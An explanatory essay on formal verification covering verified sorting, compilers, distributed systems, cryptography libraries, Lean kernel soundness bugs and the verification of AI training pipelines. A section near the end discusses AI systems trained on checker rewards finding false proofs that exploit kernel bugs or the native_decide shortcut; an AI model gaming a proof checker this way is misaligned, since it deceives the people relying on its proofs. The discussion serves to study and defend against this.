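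The team split the proof into 179 contracts for methods, blocks of code and lemmas to make it manageable. For example, the contract for the grouping step guarantees that every block belongs to a single bucket, which the step that moves the blocks requires. One almost trivial lemma is that the number of times a value occurs in a range equals the sum of its counts in the left and right parts. Stating this once avoided repeating the argument in many other proofs. The team also defined "in order" in two ways, as each element being at most as large as the next, and as each element being at most as large as every later one. The first is easier to prove and the second is easier to use, so the team proved them equivalent and switched between them.

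The hardest code to find invariants for included the search that decides which bucket an element belongs to:

```
b = 1
repeat log2(k) times:
    b = 2*b + (1 if tree[b] < value, otherwise 0)
return b - k
```

Here k is the number of buckets. Suppose there are four, with boundaries 10, 20 and 30, and the tree holds 20, 10 and 30 at positions 1, 2 and 3. For the value 25, b goes from 1 to 3 to 6, and 6 − 4 is 2. Counting from 0, that is the bucket for values above 20 and up to 30. The code is fast because it has no "if" branches for the processor to predict, but the meaning of b is obscure. The team therefore wrote an ordinary binary search beside it as proof-only ghost code, in effect their own trusted reference, and showed that the two correspond at every step.

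KeY handles operations on individual bits poorly, so the team checked three small methods with other tools. For some methods with a single 32-bit input, they ran every possible input, as Beckert and colleagues explain in the extended version. Testing can cover everything a proof would for a function that small, because it has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take roughly four seconds to run at a billion tests a second.

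The project took about four person-months for 900 lines of Java, or about a tenth of a working day per line. That is half the time per line that verifying TimSort took, and the theorem is much stronger. The team wrote 2,500 lines of annotations and chose 3,932 of about a million proof steps by hand. Of the contracts, 114 needed fewer than ten manual steps each, while one method in the block-moving code needed 836. Beckert and colleagues call the collaboration between verification experts and algorithm designers essential.

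The verified code was 1.33 to 1.83 times as fast as the sorter in OpenJDK 20 on large arrays of random numbers, across three different processors. OpenJDK's sorter was still faster on arrays that were already nearly in order, because it detects them and does almost no work. The annotations add no run-time overhead, since the Java compiler treats them as comments. Verifying the tree search took a lot of work, but after the team tuned other parts of the program for a 16% gain, the proofs went through again almost automatically. The team thinks the difficulty of the proof depends mainly on how much an optimisation changes the way the program represents its data.

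This is strong evidence that proof and speed are compatible, but the case was favourable. One of the team had translated the sorter from C++ for the project, so it wasn't code that millions of people already relied on. The proof covers only whole numbers and only the sequential version of the algorithm, not the parallel one.

### Safety and liveness

The proof attempt revealed a bug in the original version, which could run forever on an array that contained the same value many times. The C++ code had the same flaw, but it can't run forever with the default settings.

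A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, a sorter must never write outside its array, and it must never return an array that is out of order. If a program violates a safety property, a recording of the run up to the moment of violation is enough to show it. A sorter that never finishes still meets the ordering requirement, because it never returns an array. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the sorter returning. No finite recording can show that the sorter will never return, because it might still finish a second later.

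A proof of a safety property usually relies on an invariant, while a proof that a program finishes needs a variant, like the remainder in Hoare's division example. In textbook quicksort, the variant is the size of the part still to sort, which shrinks because each round removes the pivot. In ips4o, the boundary elements stay in the buckets, so the proof needs another argument. If two elements go to different buckets, every bucket is smaller than the array because none contains both elements. When all the elements are equal, no such pair exists, so that case needs separate treatment.

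A program that does nothing often satisfies a specification with only safety properties. A liveness property rules that out, but it may be too weak, because "eventually" sets no time limit. Engineers can set a deadline instead. "The program stops within five seconds of a request" is a safety property, because after five seconds anyone can see whether it has failed. The proof then needs a model of time, as the analysis of seL4's worst-case running time did.

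### Secrecy, other threads and the clock

A sorting function can be checked one run at a time, but checking secrecy requires comparing two runs. If they differ only in the secret, an outsider should see the same thing in both. Even full functional correctness doesn't guarantee secrecy. Suppose a specification lets a function return either 0 or 1, and the code returns a secret bit. Every run meets the specification, but the function reveals the secret.

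Confidentiality took the seL4 team much more work than integrity, partly because they first had to remove such choices from the specification. They also changed the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, because its decisions could leak information across the whole system. Klein and colleagues report that the proof exposed further channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most of these were conditions on how to set up the system rather than faults in the code.

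Concurrent programs are harder still because the number of possible runs grows so quickly. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. A proof doesn't list these orders, but its invariants have to hold in all of them. In seL4, the code that updates a list often breaks an invariant for a few lines and then restores it. This is harmless if nothing else runs in between, but in a concurrent program another thread may read the list while the invariant is broken.

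Weak memory on real processors adds another complication, because threads may see one another's writes in a different order. One thread can store a result and then set a "ready" flag, and another can see the flag but still read the old result. According to *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025), most tools for such processors handle only safety properties. Liveness is harder because it needs assumptions about fairness. A thread waiting for a lock will eventually get it only if the system doesn't keep giving the lock to others. In a distributed system, messages can also arrive late or never, and a machine waiting for a reply can't reliably distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

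Timing comes last because most models of a program leave it out. For example, a function might compare a guess with a password letter by letter and stop at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more letters match before that point. An attacker who can measure the time can find the letters one at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion.

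The standard defence is constant-time code, in which the secret doesn't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. Checking this again means comparing two runs, and people have to do it on the machine code because a compiler can undo the programmer's precautions. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, extends Hoare's method to such comparisons. But even constant-time code can leak through the internal workings of a processor, such as its predictions of which instructions come next. Nasrabadi (2025) addresses some of these leaks in a thesis on verifying the machine code of cryptographic protocols. Such a proof depends on a model of the chip, and manufacturers don't publish every detail of how their chips work.

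### Why the order of addition matters

Beckert and colleagues avoided another difficulty by sorting only integers. Even when machine integers wrap round, (a + b) + c is always equal to a + (b + c). This isn't true of floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and near 100 million the available values are 8 apart. With a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1:

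```
(a + b) + c  =  0 + 1                          =  1
a + (b + c)  =  100,000,000 + (-100,000,000)   =  0
```

In the second line, b + c should be −99,999,999. No 32-bit floating-point number has that value, so the machine rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

A prover therefore can't rearrange a sum as it would with integers. Splitting a long sum among several processors changes the order of addition, so the fast version may not exactly equal a simple reference, even though both are reasonable. The usual substitute for proving them equal is to prove a bound on the error. For n numbers, a standard bound is roughly (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. In this example the bound is about 24, which is valid but useless when the true answer is 1. A better bound requires a precondition that rules out large numbers that cancel.

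Some properties of floating-point code can be proved. The rounding rules are exact, so two programs that perform the same operations in the same order can be proved to give identical results. Proofs of memory safety mostly don't depend on the floating-point values. Proof is difficult when the specification concerns the numerical result and the order of operations can vary.

### Questions to ask of a component

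The successful proofs had several conditions in common. The specification was short compared with the code, so people could check it. The program's state was discrete, made of things like integers and lists. The interfaces were clear. Some methods in ips4o take 11 arrays, for example, and the proof needed an explicit guarantee that no two of them overlap. Where the code was obscure, a simpler reference helped. Few programs meet all these conditions, but someone considering a proof about a component of an AI system can ask:

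- Can somebody write down what the component must do, briefly enough for another person to check?
- Would a useless program, such as one that refuses every request, also satisfy that specification?
- Is the state discrete, or does the property depend on floating-point results or a neural network's output?
- What other code can change the component's data or bypass it?
- Is there a standard, an older version or a slow, simple program to compare it with?
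- Does the property concern one run, or does it compare two, as secrecy does?
- Must something eventually happen, and if so, by when and under what assumptions about other programs?
- Can several requests arrive at once?
- Does the property depend on timing or on details of the hardware?
- How often will the specification change?

Proving that a component limits an AI agent's spending to $100 is within reach of current methods. The specification is short, and the state is one whole number, the total spent in cents. Refusing every payment would satisfy the limit, so the specification must also require the component to accept any payment that stays within it. The proof has to cover concurrent requests, because if two payments of $60 arrive together and both checks read a total of zero, the agent spends $120. It also has to assume, or show, that the agent can't pay by another route.

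If the component also has to refuse fraudulent payments, that property is hard to prove because nobody has a precise definition of fraud. A neural network might estimate which payments are fraudulent, and a proof could then establish that no payment it flags goes through. Testing would still be needed to check whether it flags the right ones.

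## How can verified software still fail?

When verified software fails, the fault is usually in the unverified code around the verified part. Studies of a compression library, a C compiler and three distributed systems all found bugs there, and almost none in the code the proofs covered. Less often, the specification is wrong, nobody has run the proof, or the proof checker accepts something false. Faulty checkers used to be a minor worry because a proof written in good faith was unlikely to trigger the fault. They became a bigger worry in 2026, when people working with AI models found several ways to make the Lean proof checker accept false theorems.

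### A compression library and the code around it

Lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had translated the library, got the translation to pass the library's test suite and then proved it correct. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for all data smaller than 1 GB and at every compression level.

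A post on kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break the library. The blogger gave a Claude agent a copy without the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 attack files by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

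One bug was in the code that unpacks ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and the code tried to read that many bytes without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program checks the sizes first.

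The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It calculates this sum with 64-bit integers, so the largest possible n makes it wrap round:

```
24 + (2^64 - 1)  =  2^64 + 23,  stored as 23
```

The runtime reserved only about 23 bytes, so the program wrote past the end of them when it read in the file. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in binary search, but here it was in the runtime, which the proof didn't cover. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had the bug.

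Round-trip theorems don't cover files that an attacker wrote, so this one couldn't have ruled out either bug. The clean result wasn't all due to the theorem either, because the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean prevents in most programs, even those without proofs. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system. One comparison in the archive code would have protected lean-zip from both bugs, though the runtime would still have been faulty for other programs.

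### Random programs against a verified compiler

Researchers had found much the same pattern 15 years earlier. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Csmith avoids anything the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one right result. If one compiler's version of a program behaves differently from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

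One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. It mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. The code CompCert produced returned 0 because CompCert had treated a signed comparison as an unsigned one, in which −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which interprets the source code and which the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

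Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction stores an offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, and CompCert generated an offset of −44,432. The proof still held because it relied on the model, which didn't match the real processor in this respect. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the bugs did no harm.

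Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where most optimisations happen and where its proof does apply, after about six years of processor time. They found 49 bugs in the same part of GCC and 75 in that of LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations, so it has fewer chances to introduce bugs, but that is unlikely to explain why they found none.

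### Verified protocols on an unreliable network

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each one, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent. Programmers often get such protocols wrong, but the team searched for more than eight months without finding a mistake in any of the three. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

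| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the protocol to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi cleared its old snapshot before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the 11 came from false assumptions about the network or disk. Verdi, for example, assumed that one read from a network connection would return a whole request, when it may return only part. Another of the 11 was a crash in code generated from a verified function. The function lists the entries that a server has missed and calls itself for each entry, so the program ran out of stack memory when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the list that the function returns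 but not the memory it needs.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines to disable the detection of duplicate requests, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include detecting duplicates. Under that definition, the proof offered no guarantee to an application that relied on the server to add $100 to an account only once.

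The build tool had the most alarming bug. After each run of the verifier, it read the output only as far as the error count, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. A crashed prover reports no errors, so the tool would pass any program, even one that asserted something false. The downloadable copy of IronFleet also came with a prover that couldn't start, because somebody had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. As a simple safeguard, Fonseca and colleagues recommend checking that the verifier rejects a program known to be wrong.

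They also read a year of bug reports for four well-known systems without proofs. Of the 555 reported bugs, 12 were in the protocol, so a proof of the protocol would have prevented about 2%, while 70% were in data storage and management tools. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals aren't comparable with the 16.

### Proofs that the checker skipped

Libcrux is a Rust cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography. In late 2025, the library turned out to be computing wrong results on some platforms without warning. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen for fixing this quietly and reported further defects in its libraries. One was in hpke-rs, a related encryption library, where a 32-bit counter that should give each message a different number wraps back to zero. With some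 ciphers, a repeated number lets an attacker forge messages. Java's LinkedList has the same kind of bug, with much milder consequences.

A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan admitted introducing the platform bug but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Bhargavan also described HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Over nine years, most of its bugs were in about 1,800 lines of unverified C support code, even though the library also had 135,000 lines generated from verified code. But the developers twice found that the specification itself was wrong.

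Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* answered with three errors in the formal text about ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The easiest to follow concerns rounding. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2, divide, and round down. ML-KEM compresses numbers by dividing by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits, so it should add half of that. The specification adds 1,664 again. For d = 4 and an input of 0:

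```
correct:         (0 + 8) / 16     =  0     (rounded down)
specification:   (0 + 1664) / 16  =  104
```

Symbolic Software slightly overstates this error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input. That is true for four of the five values of d it lists, but when d is 11, both formulas give 0 for an input of 0.

In another error, the specification of encryption leaves out a step and so adds numbers written in two incompatible forms. The remaining error is a lemma that every 12-bit value fits in a single bit, although such values go up to 4,095. Somebody apparently copied the lemma for 1-bit values and forgot to change the number.

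No sound checker would accept that lemma, but the checker had never been run on it. Cryspen's build settings classed the file as slow and by default "admitted" slow files, which means accepting their proofs unchecked. Admitting a proof is normal during development, since it lets a programmer postpone a hard lemma and work on the rest. But Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the checks back on. The project's status page listed the file as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "lax", meaning only loosely checked.

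In all three cases the Rust code was right and the formal text was wrong, so the errors put no user at risk, and Bhargavan's statement holds for the code that people run. But nobody can prove that correct code matches a wrong specification, so the missing proofs would have failed if somebody had run them, exposing the two mistakes in the specification. Bhargavan had also written that every change must pass verification of all the code before it is merged, which is hard to reconcile with those build settings. The critics had the better evidence on whether a machine had checked what the documentation listed as proved.

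Both firms had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen's business depends on trust in verified code, and Symbolic Software's post ends with an invitation to hire the firm. Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then merged the same fixes under the chief executive's name. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". But the specification and build settings are public, so readers can check the main findings without trusting either company.

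In *Verification Theatre*, a Symbolic Software paper, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, made decryption fail in Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what was proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

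### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even when a proof is complete and somebody runs it through a checker, the result can be wrong if the checker has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement. One such bug turned up in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century when, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

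The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They traced the fault to nested types in their postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length.

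A nested type contains itself inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel generates a helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A meaningless expression there was enough to derive False. Ordinary Lean code couldn't exploit the bug, because the front end checks the expression before the kernel receives the definition. The proof of False needed metaprogramming (code that generates other code) to pass the definition straight to the kernel.

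Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one field from a structure, Nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof put an expression that exploited this bug in the place that Lean's kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

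Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. Rocq, whose kernel checks Anthropic's library proofs, has a long record of them. In 2020, when it was still called Coq, Sozeau and colleagues wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found about one critical bug a year.

### What an independent checker can catch

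Lean can export a finished proof for other programs to check. Lean (2026) lists several of these programs, called kernels, including Nanoda and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself, and hosts a site where anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. Lean's developers promised to invest in more checkers after the Collatz episode. Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people or machines that might cheat, had also failed to catch the faulty kernel.

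The next two months were a good test of this approach. In August, Lean's developers fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which could also get past Comparator. In September, they fixed another three, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

One of Selsam's bugs was in how the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal. If it had confirmed that a equals b and that b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. But the kernel's equality test can fail to recognise some equal expressions, so the result for a and c depended on what the kernel had tested before. Another bug was in the code that decides whether an expression is a proposition. If the kernel couldn't determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped a safeguard. The last was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object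 so that it can free the memory when none are left. The counter had only 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make it wrap round. The kernel would then use freed memory, which the attacker could exploit to produce a proof of False.

| Fault on Lean's side | What happened with Nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in a nested type | Not affected, but an older version passed the Collatz disproof because of its own bug |
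| Equality depends on earlier tests | Rejected both known exploits |
| "No" when the kernel can't tell | Accepted the false proof |
| Reference counter wraps round | Not affected |

An up-to-date copy of Nanoda would therefore have caught three of the four bugs. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug Nanoda missed, but lean4lean did have the nested-type bug, because its programmers had ported that part from the official kernel. A checker that shares another's code, design or runtime can share its mistakes, so a second checker written from scratch in another language is more useful than several close copies.

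A second checker helps enormously when proofs are written in good faith. If such a proof had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bug in each checker, and the bugs were unrelated, its chance of hitting bugs in both would be one in a trillion. This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone looking for a false proof, who can try many candidates and keep one that passes both checkers. The Collatz disproof combined two unrelated bugs in this way.

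### An AI that searches for any accepted proof

A mathematician who writes a proof usually wants the theorem to be true and has no reason to send strange definitions straight to the kernel. But an AI system may have been trained with a reward for every proof the checker accepts, in which case a false proof that passes would get the same reward as a real one. Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, warned that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". De Moura describes the kernel's soundness as AI safety infrastructure.

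AI models have become good at finding such faults. Besides Selsam's three bugs and the Collatz disproof, the Lean project credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a soundness bug that it fixed on 22 July. In Selsam's case, at least, a person was deliberately testing the kernel. None of these cases shows a model getting a false proof accepted by people who had asked for a real one, but a model that can find these bugs on request could also find them while trying to earn a reward.

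A bogus proof may get through even without a kernel bug. Lean has a shortcut called native_decide, which compiles a calculation, runs it, and accepts the answer without having the kernel work it out. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses this shortcut to prove the theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's real proof in Lean took 13 million. The trick relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the piece started at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The two answers proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

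A reader could have spotted this trick by running Lean's command for listing the axioms a theorem depends on, because the list for the false proof included an extra axiom for native_decide. The command wouldn't have exposed the Collatz disproof, though, because a proof that exploits a kernel bug needs no suspicious axiom.

These bugs don't refute theorems already proved in Lean, such as DeepMind's about Signal. After a kernel fix, anyone who kept the proof can check it again, and a genuine proof should still pass, perhaps after updates for the new version. This is an advantage over testing and expert review, which people have to repeat largely from scratch if they lose confidence in the original reviewers. Rechecking only helps if somebody does it, and it can't detect a wrong specification or problems in the parts that DeepMind's and Anthropic's theorems leave out.

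### What to ask when something is "verified"

- What does the theorem guarantee, in one or two sentences?
- Which files does it cover, and what code handles the input before it gets there?
- Does it apply to the version and the processor that people actually use?
- How have the developers tested the code outside the proof, including the runtime?
- Which steps or axioms did they assume, and does the documentation match the build settings?
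- When did a machine last check every proof, and does the check fail if someone puts a bug in the code on purpose?
- Who or what wrote the proof, and would a false proof have earned the same reward?
- Which independent checkers accepted it, and were they up to date?

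## Which parts of an AI training pipeline can be verified?

Researchers have had the most success verifying the code that divides a model's calculations among many chips. Since 2025, automatic tools have checked such divisions for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, in minutes or hours. The code that selects training data and assigns rewards is also a good candidate for verification, because much of it applies definite rules to individual records. Rounding and the code that runs on the chips are harder to verify. No proof about code can show that the data is good or that the reward measures what people wanted.

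### From data to updated weights

A language model calculates its output from its input and a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step. Data code selects text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and groups them into batches. The model code predicts each token, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the optimizer uses it to update the weights. Later in training, reward code may score the model's answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

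A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a training framework splits the work among thousands of chips and adds steps where they exchange results. A compiler turns each chip's share into instructions. Much of the computation happens in kernels, which here are fast routines for operations such as matrix multiplication, not the core of an operating system or a proof assistant.

A mistake in any of these parts may stop the run or cause a silent error, in which training continues with wrong numbers. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, 24.3% of which gave wrong results without a crash. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counts 79 bugs in the way three training systems divide the work. In one case, where the loss was scaled incorrectly, developers and users needed months of discussion to find the cause. A run with an undetected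 error keeps adding to the cost of training, which can be large. *TrainVerify* estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 took up to 16,000 chips for about three months and cost about $100 million.

### A bias added twice

Suppose that a tiny model multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products, and then adds a constant called the bias. The inputs are x = [1, 2], the weights are w = [3, 4] and the bias is 5. To use two devices, the framework gives each one an input and its weight, and then adds the two partial results:

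```
one device:                1*3 + 2*4 + 5            =  16
two devices, correct:      (1*3) + (2*4) + 5        =  16
two devices, with a bug:   (1*3 + 5) + (2*4 + 5)    =  21
```

The bug is easy to introduce. If each device runs the single-device code on its own half, each one adds the bias, so the total includes it twice.

The buggy result exceeds the right one by the bias b, so the two agree only when b is 0. Programs commonly set biases to 0 at the start of training, so a test on a new model would pass. Training can also hide the bug later. If the weights stay at 3 and 4, the optimizer can learn a bias of 2.5 instead of 5. The two devices together then give 3 + 2.5 + 8 + 2.5 = 16, and the loss looks fine, but the trained model gives 13.5 when it is later run on one device.

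Equivalence checking compares the formulas instead of a few results. It tries to prove that the distributed version equals x1·w1 + x2·w2 + b for all values of the symbols, and here the proof fails. It also avoids the small numerical differences that can appear even when the distributed version is correct, because floating-point results depend on the order of addition.

### Why a falling loss is weak evidence

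Engineers usually judge how well training is going by watching the loss. Wen and colleagues at Amazon built Plumbline, a system that instead tests each part of a run against a trusted reference. In September and October 2026, they used it on five newly released models in three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed whole-run checks, which test whether a run followed its recipe and trained stably to the end. The whole-run checks were the first to find 21 problems, but only one of those was silent.

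Some of the silent problems were:

| Model | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | With the work split eight ways, the framework added up a gradient that it had already added up | Some weights received 8 times their gradient |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | The loss left out the token that ends a reply | The model didn't learn when to stop |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | The optimizer lost its step count when training restarted | The loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run |
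| gpt-oss-20b | The loading code swapped the rows and columns of some matrices | Training started from a badly damaged model |

The first fault in the table is a real one similar to the doubled bias. The last shows that the loss can fall despite a fault. In that run, the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the whole-run checks. A check of the matrices' dimensions couldn't catch the swap either, because the matrices were square.

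The loss measures how well the model fits the tokens it receives, by the formula in the code, so it can fall even if the tokens or the formula are wrong. An engineer who knew that the loss should start near 1.48 would have noticed the damaged model at once, so the loss curve is more useful when compared with one from a known good run. A newly released model often has no such run.

Plumbline relies on testing, and its central test has to allow for rounding noise. It runs one training step in the framework and in a reference version, and accepts a difference in the gradients of up to four times the measured noise. The difference reached 3.44 times the noise in correct runs and started at 4.35 for the known faults it caught. A fault with a slightly smaller effect would pass. Equivalence proofs have no such threshold because they don't compare rounded numbers.

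### From a verified system to a verified plan

In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill published Certigrad, an early attempt to prove a training system correct. They wrote the system in Lean and proved that the gradients it estimates from random samples are correct on average. They then used it to train a small image model, with performance comparable to TensorFlow's. The proof assumed that floating-point numbers behave like real numbers and that an outside library does the matrix arithmetic correctly.

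Certigrad was a new system designed to be proved correct. Today's training software has millions of lines of code written by many teams, and Lu and colleagues consider verifying all of it impractical. They instead verify the execution plan, which lists the operations that each device will perform in one training step. They use the single-device version of the model as the specification, which developers usually write anyway.

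The TrainVerify tool represents both versions as graphs in which each node is an operation and each edge carries a tensor, an array of numbers. The graphs cover the whole training step, including the gradients and the weight update. The tool replaces the numbers with symbols and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the two versions can ever give different results.

To match the graphs, the tool needs information about how the framework divided each tensor. The pieces may be copies, sections to join end to end, or partial sums to add. In the bias example, the inputs 1 and 2 are sections of x, while 3 and 8 are partial sums of 11. The two versions are equivalent if, for every input, the pieces combine to give the original tensor.

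A formula for an entire model is far too big for Z3, so the tool cuts both graphs into short stages. For each stage, it assumes the inputs match and proves the outputs match. If this holds for every stage, the whole model matches, because each stage's inputs come from earlier stages. The tool can check many stages at once, and it accepts the plan only if they all pass.

A single stage may still contain millions of numbers, but most of them come from the same formula. For example, every entry in a matrix product is a row times a column. The tool therefore shrinks the tensors as much as it can while keeping every kind of step. It keeps at least two terms in each sum, because with only one term there would be no addition to check. A sum of 16,384 products split across two devices could shrink to four products, two on each.

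Lu and colleagues prove that equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size. Their proof requires every output entry to be computed with the same formula, from inputs whose positions follow a regular pattern. They handle exceptions, such as looking up a token in a table, separately. The proof was done on paper, like the faulty one behind Java's 49 stack slots, so the result depends on its correctness as well as Z3's.

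The tool took 8 hours to verify a plan for training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 8,192 chips, and 9 hours to verify a plan for training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 chips. Both checks ran on one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory and used none of the training chips. The delay is small compared with a training run of several months, though a new plan needs a new check.

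Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three training systems, and the tool caught them all, each in under a minute on a small plan. It also found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it was built on. In one, nnScaler divided a text between devices but didn't divide the table of positions to match. With eight tokens on two devices, the second device would number its tokens 1 to 4 instead of 5 to 8.

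The proof assumes exact arithmetic, correct kernels and correct communication between chips. It also sometimes covers a substitute for the code that runs. The framework computes one statistic, the overall size of the gradient, outside the graph, so the researchers added an equivalent calculation by hand. Some models deliberately use an approximation, such as sending each token to only some of the machines. A user can tell the tool to check the exact version instead, but then the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

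The most important assumption is that the single-device model is correct, because a faithful distributed copy would have the same bugs. Wen and colleagues raise this problem for newly supported models, where both versions share the same new code. Plumbline compares that code with the model's official release and has found faults that a comparison within one framework could miss.

### Rewriting one graph into the other

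*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SMT solver is unnecessarily heavy for this job because large parts of the two graphs are identical. Its tool, Scalify, uses equality saturation instead. Scalify stores expressions in groups whose members are all equal. A rewrite rule states that two forms are equal, and applying it adds the new form to the group without removing the old one. The two versions match if their outputs end up in the same group.

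For the bias example, one rule is enough:

```
single device:            x·w + b
after splitting x·w:      (x1*w1 + x2*w2) + b
two devices, correct:     (x1*w1 + x2*w2) + b           same group
two devices, with a bug:  (x1*w1 + b) + (x2*w2 + b)     no valid rule leads here
```

Scalify also tracks how the framework has divided each tensor, which helps it locate bugs. When a program failed to add up its partial sums, Scalify pointed to the next addition, which combined two tensors divided in different ways.

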